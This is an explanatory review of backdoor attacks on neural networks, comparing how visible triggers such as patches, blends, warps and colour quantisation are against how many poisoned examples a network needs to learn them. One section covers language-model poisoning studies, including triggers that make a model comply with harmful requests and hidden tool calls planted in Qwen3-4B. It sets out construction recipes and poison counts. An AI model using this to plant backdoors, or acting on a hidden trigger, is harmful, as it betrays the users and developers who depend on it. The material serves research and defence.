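# The trade-off between how visible a backdoor trigger is and how easily a neural network learns it

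## How backdoor triggers work and how visible they are

A backdoor attack tampers with a neural network's training so that the finished model behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives an answer the attacker chose whenever an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture one label from a fixed list. Their triggers range from a bright sticker in the corner of a picture to a colour shift that hardly anyone would notice.

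Attackers usually plant a backdoor by data poisoning, which means altering some of the examples that the network learns from. Few people who build classifiers make all of their own data. Many download datasets, rent computers for the training, or start from a finished model that a stranger has published, as Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020) note in the survey *Backdoor Learning*. Somebody may look at the poisoned pictures, and a sticker is easy to spot, so researchers have been designing fainter triggers since 2017. Some of them have reported that networks learn the fainter triggers less readily.

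### A stop sign with a yellow square

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) carried out the first attack of this kind on deep networks in *BadNets*. One of their targets was a network that recognises American traffic signs, which they attacked using a dataset of 8,612 photographs. In training photographs of stop signs, they pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto the lower part of each sign and changed the label from "stop" to "speed limit". They then trained the network on the altered and unaltered photographs together, without changing its design.

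On photographs without the square, the network averaged 89.3% accuracy, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor, so a customer who ran only this test would have found nothing wrong. When the square was added to stop signs, the network classified them as speed-limit signs 90.3% of the time. Gu and his co-authors also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified the photograph as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

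The attack needs no extra code, because ordinary training does the work. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce a loss, which measures how far the network's answers are from the labels. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, write the loss on a poisoned dataset as two sums:

Σ L(F(xᵢ), yᵢ) + Σ L(F(x′ⱼ), y′ⱼ)

Here F is the network and L is the loss on one example. The first sum runs over the clean pictures xᵢ with their true labels yᵢ, and the second over the poisoned pictures x′ⱼ with the labels y′ⱼ that the attacker gave them. A stop sign with a yellow square differs from other stop signs only by the square, and the clean stop signs in the first sum train the network to answer "stop". Both sums can therefore be small only if the network responds to the square or memorises the poisoned pictures one by one.

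A network seems to learn a trigger by building a detector for it from whatever evidence the poisoned pictures supply. In a traffic-sign network with the same kind of trigger, Gu and his co-authors found three groups of neurons, in the last layer that extracts visual features, that became active only when the trigger was present.

### Terms for the attack and the attacker

The poison rate, π, is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered. Li and colleagues calculate it over the whole training set, which is the common choice, but the base should always be stated. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) compared ten backdoor attacks. For two of them, they poisoned 0.7% of CIFAR-100, a set of 50,000 small training pictures in 100 equal classes. Those two attacks can alter pictures from only one class, so 0.7% of the dataset is 70% of that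 class, or 350 of its 500 pictures.

Studies evaluate a backdoored model by its benign accuracy and its attack success rate. Benign accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger, which the attacker wants to keep close to that of a model with no backdoor. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class, which the attacker chooses. Inputs already in the target class are excluded because even a model with no backdoor would usually classify them correctly, and with ten equal classes they alone would give it a success rate of nearly 10%. Studies also differ in how much confidence they require for a success. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) counted a prediction only if the model gave it a probability above 0.85, so its success rates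 are lower than if it had counted every predicted label.

The stop-sign attack was a dirty-label attack, one that changes the labels of poisoned examples to the target class. A person who sees a stop sign labelled "speed limit" will suspect something, however well the trigger is hidden. A clean-label attack poisons only examples whose labels remain correct. In the traffic-sign case, the attacker would put squares on speed-limit signs and hope that the network learns to associate the square with speed limits. But the network can already recognise those signs by their ordinary features, so learning the square does little to reduce its training error. Clean-label attackers therefore often alter the poisoned images first to make the ordinary features less useful and the trigger more useful. Li and colleagues trace this step to early work by Turner and others.

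Attackers also differ in what they control. Chen and colleagues considered an insider on a data-collection team who knows nothing about the model but can slip a few dozen pictures into a dataset of about 600,000. Gu and colleagues considered a company that trains the model and can therefore change the training procedure as well as the data. In some of their experiments with handwritten digits, they adjusted the step size and batch size to make the training work.

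Tajalli and colleagues classify the patch and the blend as attacks that need only poisoned data, and the warp and the colour quantisation, the two faintest triggers described below, as attacks in which the attacker controls training. Any comparison of triggers has to account for this difference, because the training procedure may be partly responsible when a faint trigger succeeds.

### How attackers make the main triggers

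The yellow square is an opaque patch, meaning the attacker replaces the pixels in a chosen region with the trigger's and leaves the rest of the picture unchanged. The region can be as small as the single bright pixel that Gu and his co-authors used in their digit experiments. They put it in the bottom right corner, where the original pictures are always dark. They tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another, and for each one the network failed to output the attacker's chosen digit on at most 0.09% of the triggered pictures. Researchers now call patch attacks in general "BadNets".

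Chen and colleagues wanted triggers that a person checking the data would miss, and they mixed the pattern into the picture:

x′ = (1 − λ)x + λt

Here x is the original picture, t is a trigger picture of the same size, and λ is the blend ratio, between 0 and 1. The formula applies to each pixel separately. If a pixel has brightness 200 on a scale from 0 to 255 and the trigger has brightness 50 there, λ = 0.1 gives a new value of 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 50 = 185, a drop of 15. With λ = 0.2 the new value is 170, and with λ = 0.02 it is 197. The change is λ(t − x), so it is proportional both to λ and to the difference between the trigger and the picture at that pixel. A trigger's strength, α, is the size of the change it makes to an input. In a blend, λ controls this strength.

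The patch and the blend can both be described by λ and a mask that selects which pixels to alter. An opaque patch alters a small region with λ = 1, while a blend at the other extreme alters the whole picture with a small λ. The attacker can also use a different λ in training than in the attack. Chen and colleagues blended a pair of sunglasses into training faces at λ = 0.2, where the glasses were hard to make out, and then attacked the finished model with faces wearing the same glasses at full strength. A defender who checks the dataset in such a case sees only the fainter version of the trigger.

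Patches and blends add foreign content to a picture. The warp used by Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, adds none, and moves what is already there. The recipe has four steps:

1. Lay a coarse grid of k × k control points over the picture and give each a random displacement, horizontal and vertical.
2. Divide all the displacements by their average size and multiply by a strength s, so that s becomes the average displacement.
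3. Interpolate smoothly between the control points, which gives every pixel a displacement of its own.
4. Clip the displacements so that none points outside the picture.

To warp a picture, the attacker gives each pixel the value at its displaced location, averaging neighbouring pixels where that location falls between them. Nguyen and Tran used k = 4 and s = 0.5, and judged the effect almost invisible for k below 6 and s below 0.75. They sampled the displacements once and applied the same warp to every poisoned picture. The warp hardly changes flat areas such as a clear sky but shifts the values near edges, so it produces different pixel changes in each picture.

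Nguyen and Tran's first models reached high success rates by relying on small pixel-level artefacts of the warping, which a defender could find. They therefore added a "noise" mode to the training. They gave 10% of the pictures the chosen warp and the target label, and another 20% a randomly disturbed warp and the correct label, which forced the network to tell the chosen warp from others like it.

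Wang, Zhai and Ma (2022), in *BppAttack*, started from a finding in vision research, that people are insensitive to small changes in colour depth. Each colour channel of an ordinary digital picture has 256 possible levels, which takes m = 8 bits. Their trigger rounds every value to the nearest of a smaller set of levels, with d bits:

T(x) = round(x/(2ᵐ − 1) × (2ᵈ − 1)) / (2ᵈ − 1) × (2ᵐ − 1)

The default is d = 5, which leaves 32 levels. A value of 100 is scaled to 100/255 × 31 = 12.16, rounded to 12, and scaled back to 12/31 × 255 = 98.7. The levels are about 8.2 apart, so rounding alone never moves a value by more than about 4. Rounding can turn a smooth gradient into visible bands, so the attack uses dithering, which passes each pixel's rounding error on to its neighbours. Wang and his co-authors found that the change was so small that training with the standard loss had trouble converging.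 They therefore added pictures with other tiny perturbations that push a network towards the target label, and trained the network to ignore those perturbations.

The last construction, SSBA (also called ISSBA), uses a neural network to make the trigger. This encoder network takes a picture and a short string chosen by the attacker, and hides the string in the picture by slightly changing the pixels, a technique called steganography. The string stays the same but the changes depend on the picture, so the trigger is sample-specific, meaning that its pixel pattern differs from one input to the next. The warp and the quantisation are also sample-specific by this definition, but each follows a simple fixed rule, whereas SSBA's pattern comes from a trained network that the attacker must first obtain. *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025) lists control over the training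 algorithm as a general requirement of input-specific triggers. That is too broad, since Abad and colleagues ran SSBA with an attacker who could alter only the data.

A sample-specific trigger can be easy to see. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, includes an attack named Input-Aware, in which a network generates a new pattern for each picture. The design does not limit the size of the pattern, and the pattern is often highly visible.

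### Measuring how visible a trigger is

Perceptual stealthiness is how hard it is for a person to notice the trigger in an input. Some researchers measure it directly by asking people, but most compute a distance between the clean image and the triggered one, usually with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

The simplest distance is the largest change to any single value, written ℓ∞. Another is the total change, ℓ1, which adds up the absolute changes over all values. Mean squared error (MSE) squares the changes and averages them. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the same quantity in decibels:

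PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(1/MSE)

A higher PSNR means a fainter trigger, and every 10 decibels stand for a tenfold fall in mean squared error.

Two further measures are designed to match human judgement more closely. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019) computes it by multiplying the three comparisons within each small block and averaging over the blocks. Identical pictures score 1. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) passes both pictures through a network already trained on ordinary images and measures how far apart its internal responses are, so 0 means no difference. According to *An Effective and Resilient Backdoor Attack Framework against Deep Neural Networks* (2024), LPIPS does better than SSIM when two pictures differ in texture or style.

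Tajalli and colleagues applied these measures to four of the five triggers; their ten attacks did not include SSBA. The values below are for CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel colour images in ten classes. The one exception is the largest change under BppAttack, which comes from CIFAR-100, where the images are the same size.

| Trigger | PSNR (decibels) | Mean squared error | Total change (ℓ1) | Largest change (ℓ∞) | LPIPS |
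|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blend | 21.0 | 0.00801 | 230 | 0.191 | 0.0483 |
| BadNets patch | 25.8 | 0.00264 | 13.2 | 0.811 | 0.0044 |
| WaNet warp | 31.5 | 0.00072 | 46.5 | 0.173 | 0.0043 |
| BppAttack quantisation | 40.5 | 0.00009 | 24.6 | 0.020 | 0.0002 |

The 19.5-decibel gap between the blend and the quantisation is a factor of about 89 in mean squared error. On the scale from 0 to 255, the blend typically changes a pixel value by about 23, and the quantisation by between 2 and 3. Rounding to 32 evenly spaced levels produces errors spread roughly evenly between −4.1 and +4.1, which gives a PSNR of about 40.6. BppAttack scores 40.5 or 40.6 on all four datasets in the study because it applies the same rounding rule to every picture.

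The patch has the smallest total change in the table and by far the largest single change. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value each, or 3,072 values in all, and a 3 × 3 patch covers only 27 of them. If each of the 27 moves by 0.5, half of the full range, the total change is 13.5, close to the value in the table. A blend moves nearly every value by a little, about 0.075 on average, which adds up to 230 over the whole picture. The patch therefore looks about 17 times fainter than the blend when measured by total change, but more than four times as strong when measured by largest change, because a few of its pixels go nearly from black to white. Mean squared error and PSNR fall somewhere between these two measures because squaring gives big changes extra weight.

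Neither ranking matches what a person would see. The opaque patch's total change is about half that of the quantisation, yet the patch is a plain square that does not belong in the picture. Ranking by largest change is also misleading for the blend, whose value of 0.191 is close to the warp's 0.173 although its mean squared error is more than ten times the warp's. LPIPS, which is meant to imitate human judgement, gives the patch and the warp practically the same score, but people asked to pick out altered pictures find patches far more easily than warps. Nguyen and Tran suggest this is because people are very good at noticing a part that does not fit and bad at noticing small geometric distortions.

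A trigger's visibility also depends on its content, which pixel distances do not capture. Chen and colleagues blended a picture of Hello Kitty and a random noise pattern into face images at the same ratio, λ = 0.2. The cartoon showed up clearly, like a watermark, while the noise was still hard to notice. Wang and his co-authors say more generally that pixel distances and SSIM do not match the human visual system, and they give this as their reason for starting from vision research instead of setting a limit on one of these measures.

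The values also vary with the dataset and the implementation. On Tiny-ImageNet, whose pictures are 64 × 64 pixels, Tajalli and colleagues measured 26.6 decibels for the warp and 26.5 for the patch, so the warp loses the clear lead it has on CIFAR-10. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) reports an LPIPS of 0.007 and an SSIM of 0.943 for WaNet on CIFAR-10, while Tajalli and colleagues report 0.0043 and 0.978. Differences of a decibel or two between studies probably mean little, but the gap between 21 and 40 is large enough to matter. The quantisation is also the faintest of the four triggers on every measure in the table except total change.

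All of these numbers measure only the image. A trigger that is invisible in the image may still leave traces in the model's internal features or parameters, and *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) finds that image-quality measures cannot detect those traces.

### The trade-off as a claim

Much of the literature assumes a trade-off between making a trigger hard to see and making it easy to learn. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes the attacker as choosing the blend ratio both to keep the trigger imperceptible and to get the backdoor into the model. Li and colleagues describe poisoning attacks in general as minimising a weighted sum of errors on clean images, failures of the backdoor and the chance of detection. This sum shows that the attacker wants all three to be small,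 but not that reducing one increases another.

Some evidence that fainter triggers are harder to learn comes from researchers who have used them. Wang and his co-authors attribute their difficulties in training to the small size of their trigger. Tajalli and colleagues planned to test every attack that can draw on all classes at a poison rate of 0.3% of the dataset, but on CIFAR-10 they raised it to 2% for WaNet and BppAttack because models had difficulty learning these triggers from so few examples. Yet when the same team plotted attack success against the amount of change to the image, over 76 combinations of attack, dataset and poison rate, they saw almost no trade-off. BppAttack made one of the two smallest changes to the input and still came close to 100% success. However, the plot combines results from different poison rates, and from attackers who control training and attackers who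 do not, so it does not isolate the effect of changing the trigger.

Experiments can refute the claim only if it holds the network, dataset, labelling and training procedure fixed. The claim is then that a trigger people find harder to see will need a higher poison rate, or longer training, to reach the same attack success rate.

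## Measuring how easily a network learns a trigger

One trigger can be easier for a network to learn than another in several senses. The network may need fewer poisoned examples to learn it, or fewer epochs (complete passes through the training data). The trigger may work on more kinds of network and under more training settings. Or the trained model may respond even to a weak version of the trigger at test time. A trigger can be easy in one of these senses and hard in another, so two studies that rank the same triggers differently may both be right.

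### The resistance point

The attack success rate alone is a poor measure of how hard a trigger is to learn, because most triggers get close to 100% once there is enough poisoned data. In *Mithridates*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023) therefore compare backdoors by the poison rate they need, meaning the share of training data that is poisoned. They train models on the same data at increasing poison rates and plot each model's success on triggered test inputs against the rate. The resistance point is the poison rate at the curve's inflection point, where it stops getting steeper and starts to flatten. They also allow a simpler version, the rate at which success is midway between its lowest and highest values.

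Here is an invented curve for a dataset of 50,000 pictures:

| Poison rate | Poisoned pictures | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 2% |
| 0.01% | 5 | 6% |
| 0.02% | 10 | 26% |
| 0.04% | 20 | 74% |
| 0.08% | 40 | 98% |

The lowest value is 2%, because even a model without a backdoor sometimes gives the target label by mistake. If the curve levels off at 98%, the midpoint is (2 + 98)/2 = 50%. Success passes 50% somewhere between the third and fourth rows, and a straight line between them gives

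0.02 + (50 − 26)/(74 − 26) × (0.04 − 0.02) = 0.03

The resistance point is therefore 0.03%, or 15 pictures. The inflection point lies in the same interval. For each additional 0.01% of poison, success rises by 4 points at first, then by 20, 24 and 6, so the curve is steepest between 0.02% and 0.04%. (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's printed formula takes half of the rise without adding the starting value. It would look for 48% here, which makes little difference unless the starting value is high.)

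An attack at its resistance point works only about half the time. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov accept this because even a model that misbehaves occasionally can do harm, for instance in a self-driving car. An attacker who wants 95% success needs more poisoned data, and the resistance point doesn't show how much more. In the example, the attacker would need between 20 and 40 pictures.

### A deliberately easy trigger

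Engineers rarely know which backdoor they will face, so Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov built a reference task that should be easier to learn than any realistic one. They overwrite a continuous 5% of the input's values with a fixed random pattern and give all the poisoned examples the same label. In a CIFAR-10 picture, this is about 154 of the 3,072 values, compared with 27 for a 3 × 3 patch. They argue that a real attacker would gain nothing from a trigger this large, because a patch covering 2–10% of a picture can fool an unpoisoned model. Realistic backdoors use smaller or more complicated triggers and should need more poisoned data.

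The study used 27 models, trained at poisoning rates from 0.001% to 1%, to locate the resistance point. On CIFAR-10, the reference task had a resistance point of 0.006% of the dataset, or three images out of 50,000. All four realistic backdoors tested on CIFAR-10 needed more poisoned images. This supports using the reference task as a lower bound, but the evidence covers only the attacks tested.

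A trigger's resistance point, three pictures in this case, also depends on how the network is trained. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov searched for training settings that resist backdoors, varying the batch size, the learning rate (the step size of training) and the amount of random noise in the labels, among others. This raised the resistance point to 0.032%, or 16 pictures, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 89.3% to 86.5%. They could also raise it to 0.624%, about a hundred times the original three pictures, but the model then classified only 46.9% of ordinary pictures correctly.

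### Learning speed and final success

Learning speed usually means how fast the training loss on the poisoned examples falls per epoch. For a classifier, the loss on one example is normally −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the example's label. A model that gives ten classes equal probability has a loss of ln 10, about 2.3, and a model that gives the label a probability of 0.99 has a loss of about 0.01.

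Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, averaged this loss separately over clean and poisoned examples for nine attacks on CIFAR-10, with 10% of the dataset poisoned. For every attack, the loss on poisoned examples fell much faster in the first few epochs, and for six of them it was almost zero after two epochs. They attributed this to the trigger's explicit link to a single label, whereas ordinary classes contain many difficult pictures. They also observed that the loss fell fastest for the attacks with the highest success rates, and concluded that a strong attack must be quick to learn.

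These are averages, and they separate clean and poisoned examples best early in training. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) notes that by the end some clean examples have losses as low as those of poisoned ones.

*BackdoorBench* repeats the comparison on CIFAR-10 with a different network and three attacks: the patch, the blend and SIG, which overlays a faint wave pattern. In most cases the poisoned loss again fell faster than the clean loss, and it fell faster still with higher poison rates and stronger triggers. The study attributes this to the poisoned examples all pushing the network towards the same class, which makes their training updates much more similar than those of clean examples. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the updates are still similar, but there are too few of them to dominate training.

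The BadNets patch was the exception. Its poisoned loss fell more slowly than the clean loss, yet the finished models gave the target label to most triggered test pictures. The patch therefore looks harder to learn when judged by learning speed than by final success.

*BackdoorBench* suggests that the patch is too small to survive data augmentation, the random shifting, cropping and other changes that many training procedures apply to each picture. This would explain both halves of the result. If a crop cuts off the corner that holds the patch, the network sees an ordinary picture with a wrong label, and the loss on that picture stays high however well the network has learned the trigger. Test pictures are not cropped, so the patch is always there when the attack is tested. Li, Koren and colleagues trained without augmentation because they expected it to weaken backdoors, and the patch was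 one of the six attacks whose loss vanished within two epochs. This fits the explanation, but the two studies also used different networks, so augmentation may not explain the difference.

Training loss could also fall quickly without the attack succeeding, because a network can memorise its poisoned pictures, bringing their loss down to zero, without learning anything that carries over to new ones. Training loss alone therefore cannot show whether a backdoor works.

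Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, use the word "speed" for something that has nothing to do with epochs. They train a model to minimise

L(clean examples) + β × L(poisoned examples) + a penalty on the model's complexity

where the weight β runs from 0, which ignores the poisoned examples, to 1, which counts them in full. For each β they measure the fully trained model's loss on triggered test inputs. Their measure of speed is how steeply this loss falls as β starts to rise from 0, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. Giving the poisoned examples half weight has much the same effect as including half as many of them, so the measure is closer in spirit to the resistance point than to a loss curve. Cinà and colleagues found that a strong complexity penalty slows the learning of backdoors, and that some models with such a penalty resist them while still classifying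 clean inputs accurately.

### Other networks and weaker triggers

A trigger that works on one network may do much worse on another. *BackdoorBench* compares five attacks on three architectures. The blend had similar success on all three, and the patch did especially well on VGG19-BN. The sample-specific triggers SSBA, WaNet and BppAttack generally did worse on VGG19-BN than on the other two networks, which have residual connections. These are shortcuts that carry a layer's input past that layer. The paper suggests that they may amplify the trigger's signal, but the three networks differ in other ways too. The patch would therefore look easier to learn, relative to the three fainter triggers, in an experiment on VGG19-BN alone than in one on a residual network.

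The dependence can be stronger outside classification, for example in object detection, where a model has to find and label the objects in a scene. *BadDet+* (2026) reports that for one of its two attack goals, the earlier BadDet poisoning method worked on only two of the tested architectures, and only at poison rates above 50%.

*BackdoorBench* trains models with triggers blended at ratios from 0.01 to 0.4, then attacks each model at all of those ratios to test the effect of changing a trigger's strength after training. Triggers above a certain strength usually activated the backdoor, while weaker ones often failed. Models that successfully learned a weak trigger tended to respond to a wider range of strengths than models trained on a strong one, and higher poison rates widened the range further. A faint training trigger may therefore need more poisoned examples but produce a backdoor that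 responds to a wider range of strengths. It also means that a study that trains on a faint trigger and tests with a strong one will report more success than one that keeps the trigger faint throughout.

### Poison rate and number of poisoned examples

Within one dataset, the poison rate and the number of poisoned examples carry the same information, since 1% of CIFAR-10 is always 500 pictures. Between datasets they can give opposite rankings. Multiplying Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's resistance points for the reference task by the size of each training set gives these numbers:

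| Dataset | Training examples | Resistance point | Poisoned examples (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures) | 50,000 | 0.006% | 3 |
| RTE (pairs of text passages) | 2,490 | 0.402% | 10 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 60,000 | 0.035% | 21 |
| CelebA (smiling or not) | 162,770 | 0.031% | 50 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 1,281,167 | 0.004% | 51 |

Poisoning ImageNet requires a poisoning rate a hundred times lower than poisoning RTE does, but about five times as many poisoned examples. The table can't show which quantity matters, because the tasks, networks and length of training also differ between the datasets. To find out, researchers have to keep the trigger the same and vary the amount of clean data.

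In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They used about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of text per parameter. They also trained the two smallest models on half and on double that amount, which separates the effect of more data from that of a larger model. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

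Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger (a short fixed string), then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. These documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, a more than 20-fold difference, yet the attack was about as effective on both. The backdoor also appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents in each run.

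The pattern held when they fine-tuned finished models, that is, trained them further on a smaller dataset. GPT-3.5-turbo learned to answer in German after a trigger in more than 80% of cases once there were between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they trained to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, they fitted the equation

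attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^b)

where n is the size of the dataset and b the number of poisoned examples. To hold success constant, b has to grow only as the logarithm of the logarithm of n. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples adds ln(ln 100,000/ln 1,000)/ln(1/0.86), or about 3.4 poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues warn that other equations might fit the same range about as well, so this one is a poor guide to much larger datasets.

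The required number of poisoned examples is constant only while the rest of the training stays the same. Lowering the learning rate for GPT-3.5-turbo by a factor of 16 raised the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. Packing many poisoned examples into the same training step also made each one less effective, perhaps because the model takes fewer steps on poisoned data. The number is harder to interpret for image classifiers, because they usually train on each picture many times. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained their CIFAR-10 models for ten epochs, so each model trained on the three poisoned pictures ten times, for 30 exposures in total.

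The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on what the model has to learn. *SilentCall* (2026) planted hidden tool calls in Qwen3-4B, a small language model, and varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 runs. No backdoor reached 90% success with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half of the data. Success became common only from about 1,000 poisoned examples. The share of poisoned data did not predict which runs would succeed.

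Both studies support reporting the number of poisoned examples along with the poisoning rate, at least for language models. Neither tested a fainter trigger, so they do not show whether one would require more poisoned examples.

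## Experiments on faint, warped and sample-specific triggers

The most direct test of the trade-off is to make one trigger fainter and count how many more poisoned examples the network then needs. Few researchers have done this. Most have compared different kinds of trigger, such as a patch and a warp, which differ in visibility but also in size, shape and often how the attacker trains the model. Much of this evidence dates from 2019 to 2023, and the two newest studies are from November 2025 and October 2026.

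At poison rates of 1% or less, the faintest triggers have usually done worst, but most of the differences between triggers disappear at rates of 5% or 10%.

### One corner pattern at four strengths

In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) ran an early test of a single trigger at several strengths. The trigger was based on a black-and-white pattern of 3 × 3 pixels in the corner of a CIFAR-10 image. They added a fixed amount, the amplitude, to the image's pixels where the pattern is white and subtracted it where the pattern is black, rather than pasting the pattern over the image. They did this in all three colour channels and clipped the results to the range 0 to 255.

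An amplitude of 255 gives the ordinary opaque patch, because it makes every pixel in the patch fully white or fully black. At an amplitude of 16, a pixel with a value of 120 changes only to 136 or 104. The amplitude is thus the trigger strength α, and the pattern's shape and position stay the same.

The attack was clean-label, with dogs as the target class. Turner and his co-authors first gave each picture an adversarial perturbation, a small change calculated to make a separate network misclassify it. Without this step, clean-label poisoning hardly worked. Even when they poisoned a quarter of a class, the attack's success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes.

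They then compared amplitudes of 16, 32, 64 and 255. With 75 poisoned pictures (1.5% of the dogs and 0.15% of the dataset), the attack failed at every amplitude below 255. With 300 pictures (6% of the dogs), it worked at all four amplitudes. Success rose by a similar amount with each doubling from 16 to 64, then stayed about the same up to 255.

The trade-off appeared only when poisoned pictures were scarce. An attacker with 300 of them could cut the trigger to a quarter of its full strength with almost no loss of effectiveness, but an attacker with 75 could not.

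The experiment covers only one target class, and the tested numbers of pictures are far apart, so it shows only that the fainter triggers needed more than 75 pictures and at most 300. When Turner and colleagues repeated the attack on all ten classes at an amplitude of 16, they again needed at least 300 pictures for the attack to succeed, although some of that success depended on showing the full-strength trigger at test time.

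The training pictures also contained an adversarial perturbation, which could be much larger than the trigger. The size of each change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. The perturbation could be as large as 300, while the trigger alters 27 values, so at an amplitude of 16 its size is 16 × √27, or about 83. The perturbation was therefore up to about three and a half times as large as the trigger. Making the trigger even fainter would do little to hide the attack from someone checking the training data, though it would still help at test time, when the picture carries only the trigger.

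Bright triggers can fail too. With frogs as the target class, the original one-corner pattern became almost useless when the pictures were randomly flipped and cropped during training. Copying the pattern into all four corners fixed this, and the attack then worked better with the flips and crops than without them.

### A noise patch in a driving simulator

Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, found a similar effect outside image classification. Behavioural cloning trains a network to copy an expert's action in each situation. Their expert was a program that drives a simulated racing car, choosing among five actions based on a 96 × 96 pixel view of the track. They put a 3 × 3 patch in the top left corner of some of the frames in which the expert pressed the accelerator. They left the recorded actions unchanged, so this was again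 a clean-label attack.

The patch was either solid red or grey noise generated once and reused in every poisoned frame. The attack poisoned 5% of the accelerator frames, or 2.31% of all frames, and the results are averages over ten training runs. The network output "accelerate" for 96.5% of frames with the red patch and 80.4% of frames with the noise patch. Without a patch, it did so for 30.8% of frames, since accelerating is often correct. The red patch therefore achieved about 95% of the possible rise from 30.8% to 100%, and the noise patch about 72%.

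The noise patch reached nearly full control once Kalra and colleagues poisoned 20–25% of the accelerator frames, four to five times the share that the red patch needed. They also tried a patch that brightened the corner by 40 levels out of 255. In a separate comparison at 5% poisoning, it gave 88.1% control, against 97.9% for red and 85.1% for noise. The researchers concluded that the trade-off between stealth and performance exists but is smaller than they had expected.

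The gap mattered more when they used the backdoor to make the car crash. They limited themselves to 100 triggered frames per drive and picked moments when the network was almost certain of some action other than accelerating. The average score fell from 833 to −4,732 with the red patch, but only from 858 to 577 with the noise patch.

Faintness may not explain why the noise patch did worse. The red square is a uniform block of a colour that is rare on the track, while the noise is a random texture, so they differ in more than contrast. Kalra and colleagues also judged the patches' visibility by their design rather than measuring it.

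### Warps and hidden patterns at low poison rates

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found a much sharper drop in an older comparison, published in *Poison Ink*. To make their own trigger, they trace the edges of the objects in a picture, paint them in one fixed colour, and use a neural network to hide this coloured drawing in the original picture. The trigger is sample-specific because the edges differ from picture to picture.

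Zhang and colleagues assumed an attacker who can alter only the data, and tested seven triggers on CIFAR-10 with a VGG-19 network. Two of the triggers were new. SPM adds a faint checkerboard to the whole picture, and LSB hides a message in the last binary digit of the colour values, which changes each value by at most one level out of 255. The table leaves out the seventh trigger, an artificial reflection that is easy to see. To measure visibility directly, they showed 30 volunteers pairs of pictures and asked which was the clean one. The column "volunteers fooled" is the share of wrong answers, so 50% would mean guessing.

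| Trigger | PSNR (decibels) | Volunteers fooled | Success at 1% | Success at 3% | Success at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blend | 21.3 | 0% | 84.8% | 89.4% | 93.1% |
| SIG (wave pattern) | 25.1 | 0% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| BadNets patch | 25.7 | 0% | 61.8% | 66.6% | 67.8% |
| SPM (checkerboard) | 38.9 | 16.7% | 57.2% | 58.5% | 57.4% |
| Poison Ink | 43.0 | 46.7% | 10.5% | 94.2% | 93.5% |
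| LSB (last digit) | 51.1 | 43.3% | 10.3% | 10.9% | 15.8% |

The two triggers that came close to fooling people completely were also the two that failed at a 1% poison rate. Their success rates of just over 10% probably come from pictures that already belonged to the target class, which Zhang and colleagues do not seem to have excluded. Poison Ink's success rate rose to 94.2% at a 3% poison rate, so it needed between 500 and 1,500 poisoned pictures to work.

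The patch and the checkerboard scored lower for a different reason. Zhang and colleagues averaged each success rate over test pictures that they left alone, flipped, shrank, rotated or cropped. At a 10% poison rate, the patch succeeded on 100% of the untouched pictures and the checkerboard on 99.9%, but the checkerboard dropped below 10% on shrunken or cropped ones. Raising the poison rate from 1% to 10% improved neither trigger's score much, which suggests that the network had already learned both from the 500 pictures poisoned at 1%. The checkerboard is therefore an exception to the trade-off, because at 38.9 decibels it is far fainter than the blend but apparently did not need more poisoned data.

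Zhang and colleagues tested two other faint triggers at 1%. The WaNet warp reached 10.83%, and FTrojan, which adds a weak pattern of fine, regular ripples, reached 10.92%. Both failed as completely as Poison Ink. At 10%, however, FTrojan averaged 98.2% and WaNet only 26.1%, even though FTrojan is 9 decibels fainter.

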